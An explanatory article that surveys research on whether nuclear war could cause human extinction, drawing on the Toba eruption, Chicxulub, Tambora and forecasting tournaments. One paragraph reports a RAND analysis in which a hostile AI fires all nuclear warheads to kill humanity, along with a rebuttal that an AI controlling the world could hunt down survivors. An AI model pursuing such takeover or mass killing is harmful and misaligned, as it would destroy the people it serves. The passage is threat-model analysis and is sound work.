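*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that people could, in principle, get an adequate diet from low-cost foods of this kind using current technology. Some vitamins or minerals might run short, but the paper found no life-threatening deficiencies. This result assumes an effective response and a rapid increase in production. It is much less certain that damaged countries could manage that than that the diet would be healthy.

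Alternative foods might help to prevent extinction even if they failed to prevent a famine that killed billions, because a small group would need far less food. A gram of dry starch or protein provides about 4 kilocalories, so a person who needs 2,200 kilocalories a day would eat about 200 kg of dry food a year. Feeding eight billion people would take 1.6 billion tonnes a year, which would require a huge new industry within months. Feeding a group of 5,000 would take only 1,000 tonnes a year.

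### Why survival may be less safe than it looks

Nuclear winter and the loss of fuel, fertiliser and medicine would affect every group at once. Survivors everywhere might also be shocked and distrustful, which would make it harder to cooperate. If the only habitable land were in one region, such as part of Australia, a single drought, epidemic or war could reach everyone. Rodriguez thinks habitable land is very unlikely to be this concentrated, but accepts that extinction would be more plausible if it were.

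A commenter on her post questioned whether survivors could protect their food, since the people trying to take it would be armed too. Sharing it could also be disastrous, because food that would last 10,000 people ten years would last 100,000 people only one, and all of them might starve if the cold went on for several years. The commenter added that desperate people might hunt edible animals to extinction and strip the land of edible plants, leaving it able to support fewer hunter-gatherers than it did in the past. Refugees could cause similar problems even in countries with a surplus.

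These arguments are good reasons to expect many more deaths than Rodriguez does. But extinction would require the same failures nearly everywhere, including on remote islands that few refugees could reach and in places that still produced food. The commenter also thought extinction in this way was very improbable.

### Larger arsenals and biological weapons

In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Carl Shulman (2020) agrees that today's arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that future wars could be far more destructive. He imagines a new arms race in which the United States and China each spend about a tenth of GDP on their armed forces, as the United States did in the 1950s, and put half of that into nuclear weapons. The United States would then spend about a trillion dollars a year on nuclear weapons, enough to buy about 20,000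 long-range missiles at $50 million each. Shulman thinks the two countries could have millions of warheads within a decade or so, and more if AI and robotics greatly sped up economic growth.

The earlier estimate of blast damage would not hold for an arsenal of that size. A million 100-kiloton warheads could wreck about 33 million square kilometres, which is 22% of the world's land and roughly ten times its urban area. No country is building anywhere near that many, but the technology exists, and economies much smaller than today's once afforded 70,300 warheads.

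Biological weapons might be a nearer danger. Shulman points out that the Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for use in an all-out war. A contagious disease could spread to neutral countries that fallout would never reach, while nuclear winter left people there hungry and hospitals short of medicine. Shulman adds that a future war could also involve swarms of drones able to kill people in bunkers.

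Distance would still offer some protection, since a collapse of travel would slow the disease. Boyd and Wilson note in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* that islands did relatively well in the COVID-19 pandemic. But an island that closed its borders to keep out a disease would also cut off the trade it needed after a nuclear war. Combining nuclear and biological weapons therefore weakens the case for refuges more than either weapon would alone.

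### Losing civilisation without dying out

The loss of industry is more likely to cause a lasting collapse of civilisation than to kill everyone within decades. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that New Zealand would probably get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree. They think extinction is unlikely because places like New Zealand could feed themselves, but they also think that running out of fuel and spare parts could reduce the country to something like an eighteenth-century farming society. New Zealand is one of the countries best placed to survive, so if this happened there, there might be no industrial society left to help others rebuild.

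Survivors would have some advantages over people in the eighteenth century, including books, scrap metal and working examples of modern machines. The climate would also largely recover within 10 to 15 years. Whether all this would be enough for survivors to recover is an open question, which Rodriguez deliberately left out of her post.

A long collapse would also leave people more exposed to later disasters, because they could not deflect an asteroid or make vaccines. This danger would probably build up slowly. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 0.1% chance of natural extinction in any thousand years. A few centuries without industry would therefore add little risk as long as the population was large and widespread, but losing industry permanently would add far more.

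Shulman thinks most of the danger nuclear war poses to humanity's long-term future is indirect. A war that destroyed several of the most powerful countries could end international cooperation, allow a lasting dictatorship to dominate the world, or lead to the release of biological weapons. Little research exists on how likely these outcomes are. None of them depends on nuclear winter, so they would remain a concern even if the lowest soot estimates were right.

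## What do the Toba eruption and other past catastrophes show?

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so scientists look for natural disasters that also dimmed the sun. The usual example in arguments about human extinction is Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. The eruption was the largest of the past two million years, roughly a thousand times the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. Some scientists have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, and in 2012 Luke Oman used it to estimate the chance that a nuclear winter would kill everyone.

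### The near-extinction hypothesis

In 1992, Michael Rampino and Stephen Self proposed that sulphur from Toba had caused a "volcanic winter" and hastened the last ice age. People today are genetically very similar for such a numerous species, as if they all descended from about 10,000 breeding adults. In 1998, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose suggested that six years of volcanic winter after Toba, followed by a thousand years of cold, had caused this population bottleneck by killing most people outside a few warm refuges in the tropics.

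Critics soon questioned whether the bottleneck was real or had anything to do with Toba. Ambrose (2003) replied that nearly every study of the question had found a bottleneck in roughly the right period, and that the cold spell after Toba lasted longer than any other of its kind in 110,000 years of ice-core records. Both points could be true even if Toba did little harm, because something else could have caused the bottleneck, and later dating indicates that the cold spell began a few hundred years before the eruption.

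### People who lived through it

Far from Sumatra, Toba's ash is too thin to see, but archaeologists can find microscopic shards of its glass and identify them by their chemistry. This lets them compare what people were doing just before and just after the eruption.

*Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption* (Smith, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) reports glass shards from Toba at Pinnacle Point and Vleesbaai, two sites nine kilometres apart on the South African coast. People lived there continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago, according to the University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption*. But this coast was unusually rich in food, so people there may have coped better than most.

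Life was harder at Shinfa-Metema 1, a site beside a seasonal river in the lowlands of north-west Ethiopia. Oxygen isotopes in teeth and ostrich eggshell show that the dry seasons were severe (Kappelman, Todd and colleagues, *Adaptive foraging behaviours in the Horn of Africa during Toba supereruption*, 2024). The inhabitants ate many land animals and an unusual number of fish, which they probably caught in waterholes as the river shrank. They had probably also started using bows and arrows. Curtis Marean, who worked on both the Ethiopian and South African studies, told ASU News that the eruption may have changed the environment but that "people adapted and survived" (*Toba super-eruption unveils new insights into early human migration*, 2024).

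The evidence from India is weaker. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kinds of stone tools in layers from before and after the eruption at a site called Dhaba. But those layers are between about 80,000 and 65,000 years old, so people could have abandoned the site for centuries without leaving an obvious gap. The team found only six shards of volcanic glass and could not rule out that researchers had carried them in from nearby sites. The older layers contained 719 stone artefacts and the younger ones 132. This might mean that fewer people lived there after Toba, or only that the layers built up differently.

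*Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026), however, reports no sign of people in south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and different tools before and after the gap. It suggests that Toba could have contributed to people dying out there. But a single eruption is a poor explanation for a 20,000-year gap that may have begun 6,000 years before it, and hostile conditions in Arabia could have caused the gap without Toba.

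Michael Petraglia, a co-author of the Indian study, said that evidence like the Ethiopian study's contradicts the near-extinction model, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago*. Sites where people survived don't show how many died elsewhere. But archaeologists can check very few places for Toba's glass, so if only a few thousand people had been left in the world, finding some of them in both South Africa and Ethiopia would be a remarkable coincidence.

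### How much did Toba cool the world?

Estimates of the sulphur dioxide that Toba released range from 70 to 6,600 Tg. Recent ice-core estimates are mostly in the low hundreds, but nobody has found volcanic glass from Toba in the ice to confirm that the sulphur came from that eruption. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023) proposes that there were six eruptions over about 10,000 years, each of which would have released less than a single large one.

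For the same amount of sulphur dioxide, models have given global cooling of anywhere from 2 °C to more than 8 °C. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, trace most of this disagreement to the size of the droplets that the sulphur forms. A given mass of sulphur reflects less sunlight in large droplets than in small ones.

Droplet radius is proportional to *M*^*k*, where *M* is the mass of sulphur dioxide released and *k* lies between 0 and 1/3. If all the extra sulphur forms new droplets, their size stays the same and *k* is 0. If it all collects on a fixed number of droplets, their volume is proportional to *M*, so *k* is 1/3. Pinatubo released about 18 Tg, and its droplets had a radius of about 0.55 micrometres. For an eruption of 2,000 Tg, the formula therefore gives a radius between about 0.55 and 2.6 micrometres. Nobody has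 measured droplets from an eruption larger than Pinatubo.

McGraw and colleagues ran simulations across this range and used tree rings formed after a large eruption in 1257 to judge which droplet sizes were realistic. They concluded that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C, however much sulphur an eruption releases. With the largest droplets, some simulated eruptions warmed the planet. The 1257 eruption was much smaller than some estimates for Toba, so this limit relies on a lot of extrapolation.

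Black, Lamarque and colleagues found more cooling in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption*, but it would have been very uneven. They ran 42 simulations with either 200 or 2,000 Tg of sulphur dioxide. Average global cooling peaked at 2.3 °C with the smaller amount and 4.1 °C with the larger. With 2,000 Tg, parts of Europe and Asia cooled by up to 10 °C, but the chance of more than 4 °C of cooling was under 5% almost everywhere in India and Africa south of the Sahara. The oceans moderated the cooling in the south, and in most simulations more sulphur ended up over the northern hemisphere.

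Sediments from African lakes are a direct check on these models. Studies of Lake Malawi found no volcanic winter and little change in vegetation, but each of their samples covered several years, so they could have missed a brief shock. The sediment of Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, has annual layers. A dark layer forms in the wet season, and a light one forms in the cool, windy dry season, when the water mixes and feeds algae called diatoms, whose remains sink to the lake bed.

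Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) examined about 450 years of these layers in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*. Just above Toba's glass they found a thick light layer and then a thin dark one, which suggests a long, cool dry season followed by poor rains. The lake was recovering within about 18 months. The light layer was no thicker than others from later decades.

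Park and colleagues put the cooling at no more than about 0.5 °C, and certainly less than 1 °C. They reasoned that 2 °C of cooling would have mixed the whole lake and left a different kind of sediment, and that the chemical signal from Toba was only about a quarter of the full range in their record. Their estimate assumes that the signal grows in proportion to the cooling. It applies only to eastern Africa, but that is one of the regions where many people lived at the time.

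### What the genes show

Newer studies of whole genomes also suggest that the eruption didn't cause the bottleneck. In *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks quotes a review by Chad Yost and colleagues, who found that genetic estimates were converging on about 50,000 years ago, more than 20,000 years after Toba. Geneticists now mostly explain the bottleneck as a founder effect. The small group that left Africa and populated the rest of the world carried only part of Africa's genetic diversity, so its descendants would be less diverse even if no disaster had happened.

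African populations had a milder bottleneck, and its cause is less clear. In some reconstructions, the ancestors of the Luhya and Maasai peoples of east Africa reached their low point 70,000 to 80,000 years ago, which fits Toba, but the decline started long before the eruption. Hawks also points out that an effective population size of 10,000 does not mean only 10,000 people were left.

A long population bottleneck is much easier to detect from genes than a short one. In each generation, a population loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic diversity, where *N* is its effective size. A crash that cut the effective size to 2,000 for 20 generations, or about 500 years, would have removed only about 0.5% of that diversity. The genetic data are therefore strong evidence that the population did not stay tiny for thousands of years, but they cannot rule out a few years in which a great many people died.

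### Oman's estimate

Oman told Overcoming Bias that 150 Tg of soot would have a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Toba was the closest comparison he knew of. He had worked on a 2009 simulation in which the eruption caused very strong cooling, and he thought Toba's effects could have been about as large and long-lasting as those of 150 Tg. He also agreed with Shulman's summary of a second argument, that human ancestors must have lived through many eruptions of this size over tens of millions of years, so the risk from each must be low.

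Oman thought the southern hemisphere mattered most, because people there would have the best chance of surviving. He thought there was a 20 to 30% chance that the nuclear winter would be materially worse than Toba in the north, but only a 1 to 5% chance that it would be worse in the south. He expected survivors to live mainly on fish and on farming without fuel or fertiliser. Two colleagues he consulted also thought the probability was very low. He had never made an estimate like this before and said he could be wrong.

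What Toba implies about nuclear winter depends on how cold it got and how many people died:

| | Real bottleneck | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Large cooling** | People only just survived severe cold. Extinction is unlikely but possible. Oman started from roughly this view. | People with stone tools coped with severe cold. The risk is lower than Oman thought. |
| **Small cooling** | Even mild cooling nearly killed everyone. The risk is much higher than Oman thought. | People coped with mild cooling, which reveals little about severe cooling. |

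Oman acknowledged that he might be wrong about the cooling, since newer papers had found less of it. He said that if the bottleneck was real despite the smaller cooling, this "would likely significantly raise extinction probabilities". The later evidence does favour small cooling, at least in Africa, but it also counts against the bottleneck. Toba is therefore not a reason to think people are unusually fragile. It isn't very reassuring either, because the Africans who survived it probably never experienced anything like a nuclear winter.

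This particularly affects Oman's figures for the southern hemisphere. If all the risk came from southern winters worse than Toba, his estimates imply that such a winter would have only a 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. But he assumed that Toba had cooled the south severely. If it cooled eastern Africa by only half a degree, then the winter caused by 150 Tg of soot, which could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C, would almost certainly be worse than Toba. Extinction could still be as unlikely as he thought for a reason unrelated to Toba, which is that Australia and several islands might have food to spare.

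### How much can a record of survival prove?

A separate problem with the argument from earlier eruptions is that there have been too few of them. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a risk from a record without failures. It starts by treating every level of risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* survivals, the estimated chance of failure next time is 1/(*n* + 2). The last column below assumes one eruption of Toba's size every two million years.

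| Eruptions survived | Estimated risk from the next one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 20 million years |
| 25 | 3.7% | 50 million years |
| 50 | 1.9% | 100 million years |
| 9,998 | 0.01% | 20 billion years |

To support an estimate of even 1 in 10,000, the higher end of Oman's range, the record would have to be several times longer than the history of the Earth. Counting smaller eruptions would lengthen the record, but they are easier to survive, so surviving them is weaker evidence.

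These percentages are poor estimates of extinction risk because Laplace's rule leaves out everything else people know. Before any eruptions, it would put the risk at 50%. The rule is useful here because it shows how little the record proves. If each eruption had a 1% chance of ending the human line, the chance of surviving 50 of them would still be about 60%. Oman's much lower figures have to come from other knowledge, such as how widely people have spread and what technology they have.

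The record also has survivorship bias, because only survivors can look back at it. If each eruption had a 50% chance of wiping out our ancestors, the chance of surviving 50 of them would be about one in a quadrillion, but anyone alive afterwards would still find that their ancestors had survived every time. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this bias, partly because a very high risk would also make it unlikely that anyone existed to ask.

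One way to reduce the bias is to study species whose survival was not necessary for modern humans to exist. At the time of Toba, Neanderthals lived in Europe and their relatives, the Denisovans, lived in southern Siberia, where temperatures are lowest in Black and colleagues' simulations. Both groups survived for more than 15,000 years after the eruption, and Hawks notes that Neanderthals show no obvious sign of a decline at the time. If Toba released as much sulphur as the highest estimates, their survival is better evidence that people can survive severe cold than anything from Africa. The evidence is weaker if Toba released much less, because both groups, like people in Africa, would have faced milder cooling.

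### How Toba differs from a nuclear war

Soot can cool the planet far more than the same weight of sulphur dioxide. In Black and colleagues' simulations, 2,000 Tg of sulphur dioxide caused less than half the cooling that 150 Tg of soot is thought to cause. Extra sulphur forms larger droplets, which cool less for their weight and fall out of the air sooner, whereas sunlight heats soot and lifts it higher.

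Oman thought location was one of the largest differences between Toba and a nuclear war. Toba is close to the equator, so he presumed its sulphur spread fairly evenly over both hemispheres, while soot from a war between the United States and Russia would start in the north. This difference now looks smaller, because land in the southern hemisphere cooled only about a third as much as land in the north in Black and colleagues' simulations of Toba. Park and colleagues also found that Toba erupted in the northern winter, when winds in the stratosphere tend to carry more of the sulphur north. The south would probably be the better place to live after either disaster.

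Toba also dropped thick ash on parts of India, and Jehn and colleagues warn that ash from a similar eruption today could cover entire continents. A nuclear war would not drop thick ash, but it would kill people directly and leave fallout.

The biggest difference may be in how people live. Foragers at the time of Toba could move, and they could switch foods, as the people at Shinfa-Metema seem to have done. Most people today rely on food that others grow and transport. Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the 150 Tg scenario, says that the world stores about 60 days' worth of grain and that a big city has food for less than a week.

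Flexibility did not save every group of foragers. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* (2026) examines an eruption in southern Japan 7,300 years ago. Populations next to the volcano collapsed, but some groups not much further away grew, and some distant ones suffered from changes in their environment. The same disaster can evidently have very different effects on people with similar ways of life.

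Modern dependence on farming makes mass death much more likely than it was for foragers, but does not necessarily make extinction more likely. If a famine killed 99.9% of people today, about eight million would remain, probably far more than were alive when Toba erupted. They would also be spread over every inhabited continent and many remote islands.

### The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs

Toon prefers to compare nuclear winter with the asteroid that struck Chicxulub, in Mexico, 66 million years ago. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022), he recalls giving a talk about how debris from the impact killed the dinosaurs. Someone in the audience asked whether nuclear weapons might have a similar effect, and he and Richard Turco began to investigate. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), Stanford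 University's announcement of a lecture Toon gave in October, describes the asteroid's effects as "physically similar, but more extreme".

Chicxulub is clearly a better comparison to nuclear war than Toba in one respect, because the impact filled the stratosphere with soot. It wiped out about 75% of known species, so, unlike with Toba, there is no doubt that the catastrophe was severe or that it caused extinctions.

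The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is hard to compare with nuclear war because it was on a much larger scale. Toon estimates that it produced about 15,000 Tg of soot, a hundred times the amount in the 150 Tg scenario. He compares the light afterwards to a moonless night, far darker than most of the world would be with 150 Tg of soot. He also says that this scenario involves about a thousand times as much smoke as the Canadian forest fires of 2017, which most people never noticed. A nuclear winter would therefore fall between the fires and the impact, but they are too far apart to show how much soot it would take to cause extinctions.

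The asteroid also killed in ways that a nuclear war would not. Debris fell back through the atmosphere worldwide, and its heat set forests on fire. Toon thinks most of the dinosaurs burned. The ocean extinctions are better evidence about the effects of soot, because fire could not reach marine animals. They starved after darkness killed the plankton at the base of their food supply.

Survivorship bias is less of a problem with the asteroid impact because fossils also record the species that died out. Toon estimates that only about 10% of mammal species survived. If humans were typical mammals, another such impact would be very likely to kill them all. People are much larger than the mouse-like burrowing animals that survived, and need far more food. But people can store food, catch fish and grow fungi on dead wood, and they live almost everywhere. The share of mammal species that survived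 is a weak guide to people's chances after another asteroid impact, and an even weaker guide to their chances after a nuclear war that produced a hundredth as much soot.

### Tambora and the Black Death

Tambora, another Indonesian volcano, erupted in 1815 and released about 50 to 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide. Europeans and North Americans called 1816 the "year without a summer". Central Europe was exceptionally wet, and famines and antisemitic riots followed.

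In *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, McGraw and Polvani (2025) argue that popular accounts of volcanic catastrophes exaggerate the volcano's role. Tree rings suggest that after the three largest eruptions of the past thousand years, including Tambora, summers on land north of the tropics mostly cooled by less than 1 °C. Climate models usually produce more cooling, sometimes several times more. Weather records show that the monsoon in Bengal was normal, although some historians have blamed Tambora for a drought there that supposedly started the first global cholera pandemic.

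Tambora was a milder and much shorter shock than even the simulated 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan. It shows that modest cooling can contribute to hunger and unrest, but it was far too small to test whether people could die out. It is more useful as evidence about refuges. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* examined 31 large islands and found that nearly all of them were affected, but less than places on continents at the same latitude. Islands in the southern hemisphere cooled least.

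The Black Death shows how societies can cope with mass death, though it did not involve a loss of sunlight. Plague killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. It badly disrupted governments, churches and farming, but they survived, and in many places labourers who lived could demand higher wages. Europe's population took well over a century to recover.

Losing up to half the population to plague did not cause civilisation to collapse, which is encouraging. But plague left fields, animals, tools and buildings intact, and the weather still allowed crops to grow. Medieval villages also produced most of what they needed. Of Rodriguez's cases, the pandemic is the closest match to the plague. After a full-scale nuclear war, survivors would face similar or greater losses while also lacking fuel and fertiliser, and perhaps losing several harvests in a row.

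## How probable do researchers and forecasters think extinction is?

Past catastrophes are too few, and too unlike a nuclear war, for researchers to estimate the probability of extinction from them. Published estimates come from personal judgement, surveys, a forecasting tournament and calculation, and range from about 2% this century to less than one in a billion.

The most detailed estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. The tournament's definition of extinction included any fall in the world population to below 5,000, so its figures include some outcomes that humanity might survive.

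The institute compared its results with older estimates, including a 2008 survey of experts by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, a 2015 estimate by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and a 2021 extrapolation by Michael Aird. Toby Ord published an estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Vasco Grilo, who writes about global risks, calculated by far the lowest figure.

| Source | Year | Method | Outcome | Condition or period | Probability |
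|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Survey of experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Authors' estimate | Extinction or permanent collapse | By 2115 | 0.005% |
| Ladish | 2020 | Personal judgement | Extinction | Given full-scale war | Under 1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Personal judgement | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.1% |
| Shulman | 2020 or later | Personal judgement | Extinction, direct effects only | By 2100 | Well below 0.1% |
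| Aird | 2021 | Extrapolation | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 1.58% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Median of 88 people | Under 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 2022 | Median of 13 people | Under 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.55% |
| General public | 2022 | Survey of 478 people | Under 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 2% |
| Grilo | 2024 | Calculation | Extinction | Each year to 2050 | 1 in 170 billion |

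Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that he meant his numbers to show only "the right order of magnitude". In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen since the book, but gave no new number. He pointed to the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START, and the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from a field in which it had provided about 45% of the funding. He also said that his original figure was not higher because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction.

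Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a similar view in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team imagined a hostile AI firing all 12,000 or so warheads to kill everyone. They concluded that it would most likely fail, and that even fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. Vermeer gave no probability because his team doubted that such numbers help policymakers. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked to kill any survivors. This objection has little bearing on a war between states.

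No climate scientist seems to have published a high probability of extinction. Oman put the probability at no more than 1 in 10,000 for a severe nuclear winter. The best-known warning is in *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), where Paul Ehrlich, Carl Sagan and other scientists wrote that the extinction of humans after a large war "cannot be excluded", which is compatible with a probability of one in a million. Baum writes in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* (2015) that "nobody knows" how severe the effects on people would be. Even *Summary of major environmental impacts of nuclear winter*, whose author largely accepts the nuclear winter research, calls a nuclear war "probably not an X-risk", meaning an existential risk.

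### Converting between the two kinds of estimate

Ladish's figure assumes that a full-scale war happens, while the others include the chance that it never does. Comparing them requires an estimate of how likely such a war is. Recent forecasting research has concentrated on that question. For example, a pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined how far experts and skilled forecasters agree about nuclear use and escalation.

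Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). *Composite model* (2026), a blog post on great-power war, lists their answers beside a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gives a forecast for 2022 alone. In April 2026, the physicist David Gross gave a much higher estimate for nuclear war, 2% a year, which he called crude (Particle News, *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear War Risk at 2% a Year*).

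| Forecast | Event | Stated chance | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Metaculus | Thermonuclear war by 2070 | 11% | 0.26% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% a year | 2% |

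With one of these figures, a worked example takes three steps:

1. **War.** At 0.35% a year, the chance of at least one full-scale war in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 1 − 0.9965^74, or about 23%.
2. **Severe nuclear winter.** Suppose that one such war in ten would put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. This is only an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for today's arsenals.
3. **No survivors.** Take Oman's higher figure of 1 in 10,000.

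Multiplying the last two numbers gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction given a full-scale war, which is the kind of figure Ladish offers. Multiplying all three gives about a 1 in 440,000 chance of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' estimate is over 300 times higher than that.

Dividing each group's forecast by 23% gives its implied probability of extinction if a full-scale war happens. The superforecasters' 0.074% becomes about 0.3%, and the nuclear experts' 0.55% becomes 2.4%. Ladish's "under 1%" is therefore consistent with the superforecasters' figure but not the experts'. The conversion is rough because each group had its own view of how likely war was, and because the example counts only deaths from nuclear winter.

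### Where the estimates part ways

Estimates of extinction risk vary partly because estimates of the chance of war vary. The yearly figures above imply a chance of anywhere from about 3.5% to 78% by 2100, although they describe different events. History does little to narrow this range. Some tournament forecasters used the rule of three, by which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. After 77 years without a nuclear war, that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year. One team found that different choices of base rate changed its estimates tenfold or more.

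In the tournament, the nuclear experts thought a catastrophe that killed over 10% of people was twice as likely as the superforecasters did (8% against 4% by 2100), but they thought extinction was seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, which soot would cause, than about war. That would help explain the wider gap on extinction. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, and others doubted that even a global war would.

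But the soot dispute alone cannot explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. The example puts the chance of a severe winter at one in ten, so treating a severe winter as certain would raise the result tenfold, and putting the chance at one in a hundred would lower it tenfold. Estimates of the chance that nobody survives the winter can vary far more, as comparing Grilo with the superforecasters shows. For the superforecasters, a catastrophe here means the death of over 10% of people by 2050, while for Grilo it means a nuclear war after which the world cannot produce enough food for everyone.

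| | Superforecasters | Grilo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.066% | 0.055% | 1.2 times |
| Chance that it kills everyone | 1 in 183 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,500 times |
| Adjustment for past wars | None | Divide by 93 | 93 times |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 170 billion | 600,000 times |

They agree almost exactly about the chance of catastrophe. Grilo's figure of one in a million is a typical mammal species' chance of extinction in an ordinary year. A critic objected that the relevant number is the chance of extinction in a year of food shortage. Grilo replied that people normally have far more protection than other mammals, and that only a severe food shortage would make them as vulnerable as an average species. This reply is an analogy and doesn't analyze famine specifically.

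The division by 93 comes from the history of war. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo combined 111 models based on records of combatants' deaths from 1816 to 2014 and estimated that a year of war has about a 1 in 16 trillion chance of killing everyone. Stephen Clare fitted a single curve with a thicker tail to past war deaths and got about 1 in 10,000, which is more than a billion times higher. Clare also argued for counting the deaths in each war instead of each year. Records that contain only two nuclear explosions are evidently not enough to determine how likely a war is to kill everyone.

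Grilo then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this result and his direct calculation. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should instead take the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher, because a probability has to reflect the chance that the higher number is correct.

The superforecasters' numbers have problems too. They imply that if there is a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of extinction is 0.2% for the period to 2030, 0.5% for the period to 2050 and nearly 2% for the period to 2100. The superforecasters may have expected new technologies to make war deadlier, but those who forecast the number of warheads expected only a small rise, to 13,500 by 2040. They may also have been inconsistent about very small probabilities. The public certainly seems to have been, since its answers for 2030 imply that one nuclear catastrophe in four would leave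 fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Track records do not show whether superforecasters or experts are more trustworthy on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Doing well on such questions is also weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

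The estimates also differ in whether they count indirect routes to extinction, such as a collapse that leaves humanity exposed to later disasters. Ord's definition includes them and Shulman's figure leaves them out.

### When the model might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

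P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the report is flawed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

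One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The American designers were experts who knew the stakes and understood the underlying physics, but they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

Nuclear winter is a more worrying example because earlier estimates omitted a whole mechanism, which scientists described only in the 1980s. Someone in 1975 who estimated the chance of extinction from blast and fallout could have calculated everything correctly and still left out what most researchers now consider the main danger.

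By this formula, if there is a 1% chance that Grilo's method is badly wrong and the superforecasters are right, the yearly risk is at least 1 in 28 million, about 6,000 times his estimate. He would have to put that chance below about 1 in 600,000 for possible error to add less to the risk than his own calculation does.

Grilo replies that being uncertain about something does not make it likely. For example, nobody fully understands the human body, yet the chance that someone will grow ten metres tall is negligible. He also argues that unknown effects are no reason to raise or lower an estimate, and that further research usually lowers estimates of extreme risks. Research on nuclear winter partly supports him, since the soot estimates for a full-scale war now look too high for today's arsenals.

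One critic pointed out that the comparison with height is weak because people have measured billions of humans but have never observed a nuclear war between nuclear-armed opponents. The critic's alternative was a program meant to print random digits that prints 200 zeros in a row. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 10^200, so a bug is a far more likely explanation. In response to the point about direction, Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, allowing for error can raise it much more than lower it.

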